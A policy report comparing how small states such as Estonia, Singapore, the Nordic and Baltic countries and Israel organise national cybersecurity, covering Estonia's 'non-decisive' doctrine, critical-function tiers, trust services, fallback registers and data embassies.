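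Singapore named UNC3886 as the group that broke into its four largest telecoms companies, but did not name a state behind it. Singapore has several great powers to worry about. RSIS (2026), published by a graduate school of international affairs in Singapore, lists the internet disruption and power cuts that American forces reportedly caused in Venezuela among its examples of cyber operations that support military force, although the United States is Singapore's main security partner. A state that names its adversary can fit its defences to that adversary's known habits, but this advantage shrinks as AI makes more criminals and activists capable of attacks.

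The governments disagree most about where to put the lead agency. Latvia and Lithuania gave the job to their defence ministries, while Israel and Singapore placed it close to the prime minister. Sweden moved its National Cybersecurity Centre into its signals intelligence agency, the National Defence Radio Establishment (FRA), in November 2024. Denmark, by contrast, took civilian cybersecurity work out of its military intelligence service. A new Danish Resilience Agency now presents the yearly threat assessment together with its ministry, the minister said in *Torsten Schack Pedersens tale ved konference om cyberkriminalitet* (Schack Pedersen, 2025).

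An intelligence agency can see foreign operations that a civilian office cannot, but a hospital that has just lost patient records may hesitate to call the agency. Nobody has shown which arrangement protects a small state better. Huskaj and Axelsson's *No Universal Blueprint* compares how smaller and mid-sized states govern the field, but it is meant to describe the models, not measure their effects.

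How the strategies treat AI depends mainly on when governments wrote them. In October 2024 Finnish officials grouped AI with quantum computing and new mobile networks as technologies whose threats "have yet to become wholly evident". Sweden's strategy, from spring 2025, covers AI mainly in one of its thirteen targets, which also covers quantum technology. By October 2026 AI was Singapore's main reason for rewriting its strategy. Finland will review its strategy only every five years unless something forces an earlier update, and Estonia's runs to 2030. Sweden usefully keeps its actual measures in a separate action plan that the government updates regularly. Finland does something similar with forecasts, which its communications agency, Traficom, produced as part of the strategy. *Cybersecurity scenarios 2035* treats AI and supply chains as crucial in every scenario.

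All nine governments leave much of their country's cybersecurity to companies. Finland reports that its central government spends nearly €300 million a year on cybersecurity and that companies spend at least ten times as much. The Finnish state therefore pays for less than a tenth of the total and can steer the rest only through rules, advice and persuasion.

Governments differ more in what they leave to allies. Estonia wants to pool skills that no small country can sustain alone, such as testing new AI systems. Singapore has no treaty ally and builds ties with many countries. In October 2026 alone, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Press Releases* record a policy dialogue with the United States, cooperation agreements with Poland and India, and S$30 million over five years for training in Southeast Asia. None of these partners has promised to defend Singapore, but Singapore would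 also lose less if any one of them withdrew.

### Estonia: making attacks "non-decisive"

In their June 2026 white paper, Raieste and colleagues aim to make incidents "non-decisive" and do not promise to keep attackers out. They want to stop incidents from becoming crises and crises from paralysing the country, and to make attackers lose more than they gain.

According to Raieste and colleagues, a campaign against a democracy has four effects, in roughly this order. Failing services inconvenience citizens. False information leaves officials answering rumours instead of making announcements. Officials lose confidence and decide more slowly. Finally, enough citizens, journalists and allies doubt that the state works. Attackers achieve this by forging the speech, signatures and records by which people recognise their government, and by choosing targets whose failure spreads to everything that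 depends on them. If the attacker's aim is to create public doubt, the defender can still thwart it after an intrusion succeeds by preserving public confidence.

This matters more when attempts become easier to make, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year, 1% succeed, and one success in five becomes a crisis. The country has 10 incidents and 2 crises. If AI lets attackers make 10,000 attempts, it has 100 incidents and 20 crises. Defenders could get back to 2 crises by keeping more intruders out, which would mean cutting the success rate to 0.1%, or by containing incidents so well that only one in fifty becomes a crisis. They could also do some of both. A success rate of 0.4%, with one incident in twenty becoming a crisis, gives 40 incidents and 2 crises.

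The calculation treats incidents as separate events, which flatters the defender. Forty small incidents in the same week, or one in a system that every ministry uses, could add up to a crisis that none would have caused separately. That is why the authors want a state to identify its shared systems first. Their six policies, in the order in which they think a state should adopt them, are:

1. Designate the Minimum Viable State, the few functions a country cannot lose even for minutes or hours.
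2. Harden the National Trust Backbone, the shared services, such as digital identity and signatures, through which people can tell that an official act is genuine.
3. Raise the security baseline with standards that a regulator can enforce.
4. Defend at machine speed, under legal powers granted in advance.
5. Mobilise total cyber defence, with professionals, reservists, students and citizens in one plan.
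6. Defend democratic trust by being open about incidents before rumours spread.

The first two policies set out where a government should spend heavily, and the third makes everything else harder to break into. Without these policies, quick defenders would achieve little, because routine intrusions would take up all their time. The order works less well for training. Auditing the most important systems, enforcing standards and defending quickly all need skilled people, who take years to train, so a state short of them would have to start with the fifth policy. The six policies also lack cost estimates, which a finance ministry would need to choose between them.

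A larger limitation is the doctrine's handling of espionage. By its standard, the unnoticed theft of a ministry's files is non-decisive, even though the attacker gets everything it wanted. Stronger identity checks and a higher baseline would make such spying harder, but the main argument concerns sabotage and the political pressure that follows it. A country that worries most about the theft of defence research would need a different test of success.

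The Forge's *How can small states deter cyberattacks* offers some support for judging defence by its consequences. It argues that small states deter successfully if adversaries refrain from large, destructive or politically decisive operations, and if the state can absorb the intrusions that do occur. By that standard Estonia has done well, with no nationwide disruption since 2007 despite repeated campaigns linked to Russia. But Estonia's ability to absorb attacks may not explain that record, because Russia may have held back because of NATO or because it preferred other targets.

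The doctrine, set out in a paper by Raieste and colleagues, is a proposal that the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs offers as a contribution to debate. Its ten authors include two ministry officials and the head of the Information System Authority, so it is closer to policy than a think-tank report, but that does not mean the Minister has adopted it, and several of its recommendations need new laws. Four authors work for companies, two at banks and two, including the lead author, at Nortal, a software company that builds systems for governments. Nortal could gain business from some of the recommendations, such as replacing old government software, so a planner should look for independent support before copying them.

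Estonia's formal policy is its fourth national cybersecurity strategy, the Cybersecurity Strategy 2024–2030, subtitled "Cyber-conscious Estonia". It covers four areas: managing national cybersecurity, making society more resilient, monitoring and preventing incidents, and shaping a secure environment at home and abroad. Its vision is a society in which digital services stay just as reliable even if the security situation becomes much worse. The white paper drops that ambition for most services. It allows functions outside the core to degrade, provided they recover on a known timetable and officials tell the public plainly what is down. A minister who follows both documents will have to explain to citizens which of their everyday services belong to the core.

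### Singapore: acting before the attack arrives

Singapore published its first national cybersecurity strategy in 2016 and its second in 2021. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reported in July that the Cyber Security Agency planned to review the 2021 strategy in response to AI-enabled threats. K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, launched the new version on 13 October 2026. According to *Singapore refreshes cyber strategy with new national tool to block malware* (Chee, 2026), the launch speech said the aim was to act earlier, on a national scale and "at the speed of the threat".

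The 2026 strategy keeps the three pillars of the 2021 strategy (resilient infrastructure, a safer cyberspace and international cooperation) and its supporting work on the security industry and skills. It also makes preparation for AI and quantum computing a separate priority. A powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects today's data. The change of attitude is only partly new, because the 2021 strategy had also promised a more proactive stance.

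The state's own role has changed more clearly. Singapore's older rules focused on the owners of critical information infrastructure, its legal term for the computer systems that essential services depend on. The government now also intends to protect ordinary users before an attack reaches them, for example by blocking known malicious websites for the whole country. Chee notes that the number of infected systems detected in Singapore rose from 117,300 in 2024 to 284,300 in 2025. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but the rise helps explain why officials no longer think users can protect themselves without help.

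Singapore also plans to use the "best available" AI models for defence, according to CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026). Those models are foreign, so the strategy depends on suppliers that Singapore does not control. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reports that Singapore and several other countries have asked frontier AI companies for more openness and cooperation on future threats. Shanmugam said that the companies had generally shown "an attitude of cooperation", according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* (2026). That attitude does not bind them, and a company could become unwilling to cooperate or lose its own government's permission to do so.

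Singapore tries hardest to stop common attacks before they reach users, while Estonia prepares for the ones that get through. In the calculation above, Singapore's new measures mainly lower the share of attempts that succeed, and Estonia's doctrine mainly lowers the share of incidents that become crises. Singapore still needs the second kind of defence for its telephone networks and power stations, because blocking known websites would do little against a group such as UNC3886, which takes care to stay unknown.

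### Nordic cooperation and defence-led models

Finland's government treats cybersecurity as part of comprehensive security, the Finnish form of total defence, in which authorities, companies and citizens protect society's vital functions together. The government's *Security Strategy for Society* (2025) sets out those functions, assigns tasks to each ministry and provides for a yearly report to the government. Companies and the authorities cooperate voluntarily, except where laws or contracts require it. Paananen and colleagues report that even competing businesses share information about threats with one another and with the state.

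A law could hardly force companies to be that candid. But voluntary cooperation reaches only the organisations that want to take part, and Finland's government sees a widening gap between those that have secured themselves and those that have not. Municipalities lag behind the national and regional administrations. Attackers who can try every organisation with little effort will find the ones that never joined.

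Sweden relies more on regulation, and its strategy starts with routine security work in every organisation. Under its principle of responsibility, whoever runs a service in normal times also runs it in a crisis, so a municipality that operates a waterworks has to keep it going during an attack. This avoids a confusing handover in an emergency, but small municipalities may not be able to perform their duties, and the Ministry of Defence admits that many lack the resources or skills. *Cybersecurity* (2025), from the Swedish technology trade association TechSverige, welcomes parts of the strategy as a big step but finds gaps in it. Huskaj and Axelsson call the approach "somewhat fragmented" because the strategy concentrates on technical measures and refers readers to other documents for foreign policy.

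Norway and Denmark place more weight on companies and citizens. The first goal of Norway's 2019 strategy was that companies should digitalise safely and be able to protect themselves against cyber incidents. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, and water ran out for four hours. The head of the country's security police later blamed pro-Russian hackers. The attack shows the weakness of leaving basic protection to each owner. Denmark's strategy for 2026–2029 offers more help with basic protection. *Denmark* (Larsen, 2026) describes support for small and medium-sized companies, a stronger telephone hotline and training for citizens. DK Havenergi's *Danish Parliament adopts agreement on strengthened efforts against cyber threats* (2026) shows that the agreement behind the strategy includes parties from the far left to the far right, which makes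 the plan more likely to survive a change of government.

Latvia and Lithuania put their defence ministries in charge of cybersecurity, and the Estonian ministry lists both among the countries that have consolidated their cybersecurity agencies in recent years. Lithuania's National Cyber Security Centre began taking over tasks from several bodies in 2018, and Latvia set up its own centre in 2024. Latvia's response team, CERT.LV, still belongs to an institute of the University of Latvia, which gives the ministry access to researchers it might not be able to hire. Having one ministry plan for both cyber and military threats makes sense in a country that expects any serious cyber campaign to come with military pressure. The drawback is that in ordinary times a defence ministry has little authority over the hospitals, banks and city councils that attackers are most likely to hit. Latvia's present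 strategy ends with 2026, and the next one could take account of AI agents, which barely existed when officials wrote the current one.

Israel assumes that attacks never stop. Its 2017 strategy has three layers of defence. First, every organisation should be robust enough to withstand ordinary attacks. Second, the state should help organisations share information, contain attacks and recover. Third, the security agencies should act against the people behind large campaigns. The National Cyber Directorate, in the Prime Minister's Office, leads the civilian work and runs a national response centre in Beersheba, while the armed forces and the Shin Bet security service deal with attackers directly.

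The directorate's legal powers have lagged behind that design. The government published a draft cyber law in 2018, but lawyers and civil-liberties groups objected that it would give officials too much power over private companies' computers. Israel still had no such law when war began in October 2023, and the Knesset passed temporary powers that December. Israel nevertheless performs well, perhaps because many of the people involved know one another from military service and can cooperate without a statute. Outsiders can see the companies and the official documents but little of the military side, so it is harder to judge how well the model works in Israel than in Finland or Sweden.

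### Could another state copy the model?

Estonia and Finland depend heavily on two kinds of trust. Citizens must believe the state when it announces that a video of the prime minister is fake, and companies must believe that the authorities will not punish or embarrass them for reporting a breach. Gert Auväärt, director of Estonia's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Cybersecurity, trust and the resilience of Estonia's digital society* that resilience depends on how deliberately the state, organisations and citizens manage risks and sustain trust. Auväärt counts the quiet reliability of digital services among the state's strengths.

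A government without the second kind of trust can partly replace it with legal duties, such as the compulsory incident reports in the NIS 2 Directive. Sweden's experience suggests that neither trust nor legal duties are enough alone. It is a high-trust country with reporting rules, yet its government finds that organisations have long under-reported incidents. The first kind of trust is harder to replace. Even Estonia has it unevenly, since many Russian-speaking residents saw the events of 2007 very differently from the government. Latvia also has a large Russian-speaking minority. An official correction will reach few people who follow other media and distrust the ministry, so a state with that problem needs credible speakers outside government before it copies Estonia's sixth policy.

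All nine states have some form of conscription. Lithuania brought it back in 2015, Sweden in 2017 and Latvia in 2023. Israel differs from the others in scale and selection. Its armed forces call up a large part of each age group, including women, test them and send the most technically gifted to cyber and intelligence units. If one recruit in a hundred has exceptional ability, for example, a country that calls up 4,000 people a year finds 40 and one that calls up 60,000 finds 600. A small intake can still supply useful reservists, but it cannot staff a cyber industry. A country without conscription could recruit volunteers who have civilian cyber jobs, as Estonia already does alongside its conscripts.

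Singapore's model needs a strong regulator. The government makes and enforces the rules, rarely faces serious opposition in parliament and has no municipalities to persuade. GovInsider's *Singapore to hold senior management of CIIs responsible for future breaches* (2026) reports plans to make senior managers accountable for breaches at critical infrastructure owners. Sweden has 290 municipalities, 21 regions and several supervisory authorities with overlapping duties, so no single agency there can issue orders in the same way.

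Other states can nevertheless adopt some of Singapore's tools. Australia, Canada, the EU, Britain and the United States already run services that block malicious websites, as Chee points out, although none has Singapore's political system. EU members also have many of the necessary powers under NIS 2. They cannot copy the speed that comes from having few people to consult, and a government that tried to gain that speed by weakening courts or parliament would damage the trust on which the Estonian and Finnish models depend.

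A large security industry is the hardest condition to copy. Israel's grew over decades from military units, venture capital and foreign customers, and another government cannot create one before its strategy expires. Finland and Sweden have smaller industries and hope to increase their exports. Even Israel does not fully control what its industry builds. In 2025 Google agreed to buy Wiz, a cloud-security company whose founders had served in the Israeli military, for $32 billion. Domestic firms also tend to sell to customers who can pay, which leaves small municipalities and clinics exposed in Israel as elsewhere. A state that buys its security tools abroad therefore gives up less than it may seem, provided its staff know how to run them and it can change supplier.

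These conditions suggest that a planner should combine parts of several models. Estonia's practice of deciding in advance which functions matter most requires little more than political agreement, and Denmark's help for small companies requires mainly money. Finnish-style information sharing depends on years of good experience between government and companies. Without that history, a government that announces such a program will mainly attract companies that are already secure.

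### Where plans fall short

The most common gap is that a strategy sets an objective but gives no body the responsibility, permanent funding and legal power to achieve it. The governments admit much of this. Paananen and colleagues describe Finland's basic funding as insufficient and find signs that the authorities lack the means to counter the most serious threats. Sitra, Finland's publicly funded innovation fund, asked for the strategy to name the parties responsible for carrying it out. The Finnish Government's *Implementation plan for Finland's Cyber Security Strategy 2024-2035* (2024) has since assigned responsibilities and metrics to each measure, but it does not provide the funding.

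Estonia's cybersecurity strategy for 2019–2022 identified the lack of coherent management as a major challenge and proposed a unit to combine the skills of several institutions. Its successor reports that nobody has yet analysed whether merging them would be sensible, and none of the white paper's six policies settles that question. Funding rose from €3.9 million in 2020 to €16.1 million in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity Strategy 2024–2030*, but it still comes project by project. It is easier to buy a new system with project money than to pay the people who must patch it every week for ten years, and AI has made patching more urgent. Some 40% of Estonia's e-services run on outdated software. The government wants to halve its reliance on such software by 2030, so even if it succeeds, about a fifth of services may still depend on it.

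Denmark shows that ministries with money and clear authority can also fall behind. In September 2025 the State Auditors concluded that the defence ministry had not done enough to protect military sites and sensitive weapons data, according to Defense Mirror's *Danish MoD Criticized Over Weak Protection of Military Sites and Weapons Data* (2025). CFPA Europe's *We should protect ourselves against serious cyber threats* summarises work by researchers from two Danish universities and a fire-safety institute, who found significant digital vulnerabilities across the country. Auditors are valuable here because a strategy records only what an organisation intends to do, and they examine what it has done.

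Netnod, which operates internet exchange points in Sweden, objects that the Swedish strategy is precise about public bodies but does not explain how to align companies' long-term incentives with national security. Network operators plan their investments over many years and have to earn a return on them. If the state wants a second cable route that no customer will pay for, it must buy the route, require it by law or do without it. If the strategy does not specify which, the state will in effect do without the route.

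Even Singapore, with its strong regulator, is slow to turn advice into a service. A government task force recommended the national website-blocking service in 2022, and officials expect to introduce it in 2027, though several other governments already had one. The exploitation window shrank from months to days in about the same amount of time.

Sweden has gone further than most in trying to measure whether its plan works. The government told FRA to develop a model for tracking the country's cybersecurity capability, with a first report due in March 2026, so that the strategy produces results by 2029, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Sweden Assigns FRA to 'Measure Cybersecurity'*. This will be difficult, because most of the strategy's own indicators track only whether a number has increased, without a starting figure or a target. One counts a rise in reported incidents as progress, because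 organisations have reported too few until now. If AI also multiplies the attacks, reports will rise even if organisations are no more willing to make them. To tell whether reporting has improved, the government will need a separate estimate of how many incidents go unreported.

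## List the functions that must not stop and prepare a fallback for each

No government can protect every system equally well. Raieste and colleagues describe two ways that trying to do so can fail. An intruder gets in through a neglected minor system and uses shared logins to reach an essential one, or a foreign supplier withdraws, slows down or reprices something the state didn't realize it needed. Their remedy is the Minimum Viable State, a short list of functions to protect first. To draw up the list, planners sort functions by how long the country can do without them, test the candidates for the top group and choose who will supply each one. They then record what each function depends on and rehearse its fallback, a second way of performing it.

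### Sort functions by how long the country can do without them

The doctrine has three tiers.

| Tier | How long the country can manage | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum Viable State | Minutes | Population, court and property registers, control of electricity and water, emergency lines, central-bank settlement |
| Regulated essential services | Hours to days | Taxes and benefits, customs, ports, most health services |
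| Wider economy | No fixed limit | Small firms, municipal back offices, consumer services |

Raieste and colleagues put a function in the top tier only if even a short outage would by itself endanger lives, public order, payments between banks, the constitutional order, the state's authority or the whole country's trust. The function must also have no acceptable degraded mode (a worse but tolerable way of working). Online tax filing doesn't qualify, because a minister can extend the deadline by a week. Online voting in Estonia doesn't either, because people can vote on paper instead. The voter roll is a better candidate, because polling stations need it however people vote.

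The property register, one of the doctrine's own examples, fits the test badly. If it goes offline for three days, some house sales are late and nobody is in danger. If somebody quietly changes the owners of 500 buildings, the damage could last for years. Planners therefore need to set both the longest outage and the greatest loss or alteration of records that the country can accept for each function. For an emergency line, the limits might be one minute offline and several hours of lost or altered call logs. For a property register, they might be three days offline and no lost or altered entries. Neither limit helps against espionage, because a fallback cannot undo the theft of a copy of the population register.

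Planners should decide how long each function can be down by assuming the outage happens on the worst day of the year. Finland, for example, can manage without some heating for much longer in June than in January.

### Choose who supplies each function

Raieste and colleagues want the state to know who is responsible for each top-tier function in a crisis. They describe four ways to source each function. The gains and risks in the table depend on where each supplier is based and which country's law applies to it.

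| Supplier | What the state gains | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The state itself | Full control | Too few skilled staff, ageing software |
| Regulated domestic firm | A supplier its own courts can reach | The same invasion or power cut hits both |
| Allies under treaty | Survival if the country loses territory | Ally has other priorities in a shared crisis |
| Commercial supplier, with rights to audit and leave | Scale and strong security teams | Company or its government withdraws the service |

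Raieste, Rebane and colleagues (2024) argue in *Government Resilience in the Digital Age* that keeping all digital systems at home creates a weakness, because it ties them to territory an enemy can reach. Russia attacked Ukrainian data centres with cruise missiles as well as malicious software. They also think that a state that tries to limit the largest technology companies weakens its own cyber defence, since those companies fend off hostile states every day.

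But large suppliers do withdraw services. In September 2025 Microsoft switched off some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that the military used its cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The government could not overrule the company's decision, even though it affected security functions. A planner who buys commercially therefore needs a contract that permits leaving and a tested way to do it. The same four options apply to functions that use a foreign AI model. Raieste and colleagues regard the systems built around the model as the strategic asset.

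In their view, the worst arrangement is one that nobody deliberately chose. For example, a ministry may have used the same hosting company since 2009 because an official who has since retired happened to sign the contract.

### The trust services underneath

Most functions on the list rely on the National Trust Backbone, which Raieste and colleagues divide into six layers:

- Digital identity establishes who is acting: a citizen, an official, a company or an AI agent.
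- Signatures and authorisation give evidence that a particular person approved an act, which any recipient can check in seconds.
- Authoritative registers hold the records on which legal decisions rest.
- Secure exchange lets one register answer another's question without handing over a copy of its data.
- Audit lets citizens see who has looked at their records and challenge misuse.
- Protected hosting provides the computers on which the essential systems run.

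A hospital in Tartu uses nearly all of these each time it checks whether a patient has insurance. The doctor logs in, the hospital's system queries the insurance register through the exchange, the register returns a signed answer, and a log records the query.

Raieste and colleagues accept that the backbone is the country's most rewarding target, because an attacker who breaks a service on which everything relies gets everything. They argue that spreading trust more thinly would not help, and that it is better to concentrate spending on a small group of separately run services, keep those services apart, have independent auditors check them, and prepare to replace their encryption.

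A rough example shows why this may be right. Suppose 20 ministries can each spend €1 million a year on their own login system, or jointly spend €20 million on one. An attacker targeting one ministry faces a much weaker defence if the systems are separate. Before AI, an attacker who wanted all 20 had to do the work 20 times, but agents can now do that work in parallel. Separate systems have therefore lost much of their advantage, although a successful attack on one still exposes only one ministry. A shared service needs internal separation to limit the damage in the same way. Raieste and colleagues accordingly recommend that no single compromise should be able to take down more than one layer.

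They also want records that an intruder cannot change without detection. An official signs each important entry when making it, and each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before. If someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one, so a recipient can detect the change without trusting whoever runs the register. AI agents should get credentials that cover one job and expire when it ends.

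### The ID-card flaw of 2017

Estonia had to test much of this in practice. On 30 August 2017 an international team of researchers, including some from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, warned the Information System Authority of a flaw in the chip on Estonian ID cards. The flaw affected about 750,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people.

The chip on each card holds two private keys, one for logging in and one for signing. Each private key has a matching public key, and a certificate links the public key to a named person. The system is safe as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one. Those cards used RSA, where working out the private key means finding two enormous prime numbers from their product. The chip's software took a shortcut that left a pattern in the primes it chose. An attacker who knew the pattern could find the primes for tens of thousands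 of dollars of rented computing per card. That was too expensive for mass fraud, but an attacker who wanted to impersonate a minister could afford it.

The government told the public on 5 September but left the certificates working, with local elections and online voting due in October. It closed the public directory of certificates to make it harder for attackers to collect public keys, and prepared an update that moved the cards to a different kind of encryption. It suspended the certificates from midnight on 3 November, shortly after the researchers published their method. The update service struggled under the rush, and officials gave priority to people such as doctors whose work depended on the card.

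Many Estonians logged in with Mobile-ID, which keeps its keys on a phone's SIM card, or Smart-ID, which works through an app. Neither used the faulty chip. Raieste and colleagues conclude that the country kept functioning because it had more than one way to prove who someone was.

The Estonian case also shows that the alternatives shared weak points. The login key and the signing key sat on the same chip, so a single flaw hit two layers of the backbone. The same Estonian company, SK ID Solutions, issued the certificates for all three methods, so a break-in there could have affected all of them. Estonia had nine weeks between the warning and the suspension because honest researchers found the flaw first, whereas a hostile service would have given no notice. Raieste and colleagues measure the time for switching between backbone services in days, which is too slow for a hospital whose doctors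 cannot log in. Those doctors need the second method on their phones already.

### A register entry for payment settlement

The fourth step is to keep a register of what each top-tier function depends on, who supplies it, where the supplier is based, and what the country will use if the supply fails. The following entry and its figures are illustrative. It covers payment settlement, the transfer of money between banks. When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the first bank owes the second until the central bank moves money between their accounts.

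| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Settling 1.2 million payments between 12 banks over a 16-hour day |
| Longest outage | 2 hours |
| Greatest loss of records | 15 minutes' worth |
| Answerable person | Deputy governor of the central bank |
| Supplier | American cloud company, under a commercial contract with audit and exit rights |
| Location | Two data centres, in Ireland and Germany |
| Other dependencies | National signing service, two telecoms operators, undersea cables |
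| First fallback | Copy of the system in a state data centre at home, with 40% of normal capacity |
| Second fallback | Banks send files to the central bank, which settles once a day |
| Who orders the switch | Central bank's duty manager, after 30 minutes without service |
| Last rehearsal, first fallback | March, with real payments; took 3 hours 10 minutes |
| Last rehearsal, second fallback | Never |

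The entry already exposes two problems. The first fallback takes longer to start than the country can wait, and nobody has tried the second.

Capacity is a harder problem, because the system normally handles 75,000 payments an hour and the domestic copy only 30,000. A two-hour switch to the copy leaves 150,000 payments waiting, and the queue grows by 45,000 an hour after that. The copy is useful only if the banks have agreed which payments go first. If wages and purchases of food, medicine and fuel make up 30% of the total, the copy can handle the 22,500 that arrive each hour and clear the 45,000 that built up during the switch in another six hours. The other 840,000 payments a day have to use the second fallback.

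That fallback relies on netting. If customers of bank A owe customers of bank B €50 million, and B's customers owe A's €47 million, the central bank makes a single transfer of €3 million in the evening. Banks that credit their customers before then are in effect lending to one another, and if one failed before the transfer, the others would take losses. The central bank therefore has to agree on limits or collateral with the banks in advance, since it could not negotiate with 12 of them during an attack.

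The copy may also lag the original by up to 15 minutes, so the status of as many as 18,750 payments would be uncertain. The banks can send them again if every payment carries a unique number that stops the system from paying twice.

Each cause of failure also needs checking against each fallback:

- If the cloud company has an outage, both fallbacks should work.
- If it withdraws the service for good, the domestic copy works only if the software runs without the company's licence checks and without tools that exist only in its cloud.
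- If the cables break, domestic payments can continue but foreign ones cannot.
- If an intruder has altered the records, the copy has probably received the same alterations, and the central bank must rebuild from the last entries it can verify and from the banks' own records.
- If the national signing service fails, neither fallback works, because the banks sign both their payments and their files with it.

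The last problem is the most useful part of the entry. The central bank can fix it quite cheaply by giving each bank a separate set of signing keys on hardware that the national service does not control.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland use the euro, so their banks settle large sums through a system that the euro area's central banks run together. A hardware fault stopped that system for most of a working day in February 2025. Some wages and benefits arrived late, but public order did not break down. Settlement between banks can evidently wait several hours, although the doctrine lists it among functions that can stop for only minutes. Payment at shop tills is more urgent, and planners should list it separately.

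### Two suppliers that depend on the same third

A second supplier is a weaker fallback if it depends on the same infrastructure as the first. Suppose two payment companies are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If half of each company's failures come from a data centre they share, both are down together at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. An attacker who knows about the data centre could also choose when both fail.

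In October 2023, the cooling failed in a Singapore data centre that two banks, DBS and Citibank, both used. The failure was not an attack, but it stopped about 2.5 million payments and cash withdrawals. Having an account at each bank gave customers little protection.

Contracts usually name only the direct supplier, so planners have to ask suppliers about at least two further levels, the companies they depend on and the companies those depend on in turn. Suppliers may refuse or may not know. It helps to look for companies that appear in many entries, starting with cloud companies, certificate issuers, cable owners and firms that provide login services. An enemy could use the finished register as a target list, so the state has to guard it as carefully as the systems it lists.

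### Rehearse the fallback with real work

In 2023, DBS and Citibank in Singapore both had fallback plans and backup data centres. But DBS could not fully switch over because of a network misconfiguration, and Citibank had connection problems at its backup site.

Raieste and colleagues call an untested fallback "a hope" and want every fallback for the top tier to have carried real traffic, on a public schedule, with the results sent to the regulator. Staff can start with a tabletop discussion, which can reveal missing phone numbers and unclear authority but not broken software. Next they can switch over on a quiet night. The convincing test is to run a normal working day on the fallback and then switch back. Switching back is often harder because staff have to move the records made in the meantime into the main system.

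Rehearsals sometimes cause outages, and hospital managers and bankers will object to them for that reason. But an outage at ten on a Sunday morning, with the engineers in the building, does less harm than the same outage during an attack. Routine use of the fallback avoids much of the problem. If a tenth of doctors log in with the fallback method every day, the hospital learns within minutes when it breaks and never needs a special exercise to test it.

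A public timetable is also risky because it would show an adversary which day a country was running on its weaker system. The government can publish the year's list of rehearsals, and later the results, but keep the dates secret.

### Run the state from abroad

The fallbacks so far assume that the country still controls its territory, but Estonia has planned for losing it. In 2017 Manuel Correia, a professor at the University of Porto, told a cybersecurity forum that Estonia had made itself vulnerable to countries such as Russia by putting so much online. Marten Kaevats, who advised the Estonian government on digital policy, replied that the country stored its data in a decentralised way and would soon open a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, as Euronews (2017) reported.

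A data embassy is dedicated space in a foreign data centre where a government keeps copies of its records and systems. Estonia and Luxembourg signed their agreement in June 2017 and Estonia's parliament ratified it in 2018, according to Digital Watch. DW's *World's first 'data embassy'* explains that the space is protected like an ordinary embassy under the Vienna Convention, so Luxembourg's officials may not access the data.

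Estonia meant the arrangement as a model, and by 2019 Monaco was preparing its own data embassy in Luxembourg. Monaco has about two square kilometres of land, so a disaster that destroyed its main servers might well destroy any backup inside the country. Its chief digital officer, Frédéric Genta, told Euronews (2019) that the country had no room to put a backup several miles away. Singapore, at around 730 square kilometres, has the same problem to a lesser degree.

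Kaevats's reply answered only half of Correia's objection. A copy in Luxembourg protects the records from fire and missiles but does little against someone who logs in with a stolen identity. If an intruder corrupts a register, the next update may copy the corruption to Luxembourg. Budnitsky's *Data Embassy* goes further and calls national sovereignty in the cloud a myth. That seems too strong for the Luxembourg agreement, which gives Estonia a legal right against its host. But the agreement binds only Luxembourg, so it does not oblige the makers of the servers and software, or their governments, to keep supplying them.

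Running a country from backup copies of its data takes more than storing them. *Estonia builds digital twin to govern state from exile* (The New Voice of Ukraine, November 2026), citing Politico, reported that Estonia was preparing to move its services to the cloud if an enemy destroyed its data centres or if troops appeared on its territory. The data embassy already holds the country's laws and its registers of citizens and land. The new plan would keep services running from Luxembourg and other European sites, using Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds together with Estonia's own state cloud. "Everything must keep running," said Tõnu Grünberg, the plan's architect and one of the doctrine's ten authors. But Allan Allmere, an adviser at the justice and digital ministry, said that no country can foresee every risk, and that in the worst case Estonia needs a reliable foundation on which to rebuild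 its digital state.

The plan's weak point is that few systems are ready. *Estonia's Digital Safety Net Slips* (Teige, 2026) reports that the auditor general, Janar Holm, told parliament on 12 November that only 13 of 122 critical information systems could run from outside Estonia by June, fewer than the government had promised. The 13 may include the most important ones, but systems that depend on one another have to move together. A land register restarted in Luxembourg is not much use if the service that checks officials' signatures has not been moved out of Tallinn. In the crisis scenario in the 2024 report by Raieste and colleagues, registers fail one after another because they rely on one another and on electronic identity.

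Running a state from abroad also requires officials who can work from anywhere and a legal rule on who may order the move. Moving too early may alarm the public, but if the government waits too long, engineers may no longer be able to travel. Most users would then probably be refugees, because an occupier would control the phone networks and people at home might put themselves in danger by logging in to the exiled government's services. Refugees would need proof of identity, school records, medical histories, and evidence that they own the homes they left. An occupier is likely to start its own land register, so the signed original register could one day determine who gets a house back.

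The plan reduces Estonia's dependence on its territory by increasing its dependence on two American companies. How well the state cloud protects against that risk depends on how many essential systems can run there alone.

Norway has taken a much smaller step. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) commits the two governments to explore secure commercial hosting of public workloads. It creates no legal rights or obligations, so a Norwegian planner cannot yet list this hosting as a fallback in a register.

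### How other states draw up their lists

Finland's government defines seven functions vital to society as a whole, including leadership, internal security and psychological resilience, which are too broad to rehearse as single functions. The National Emergency Supply Agency does most of the practical work. It keeps enough grain and fuel for months and brings companies together by industry. An energy levy funds the agency, so its money does not depend on the annual budget. A government cannot stockpile digital services, so Finland has begun to build spare capacity instead. A 2022 law provides for reserve accounts that would let people keep making payments if their own bank's systems failed.

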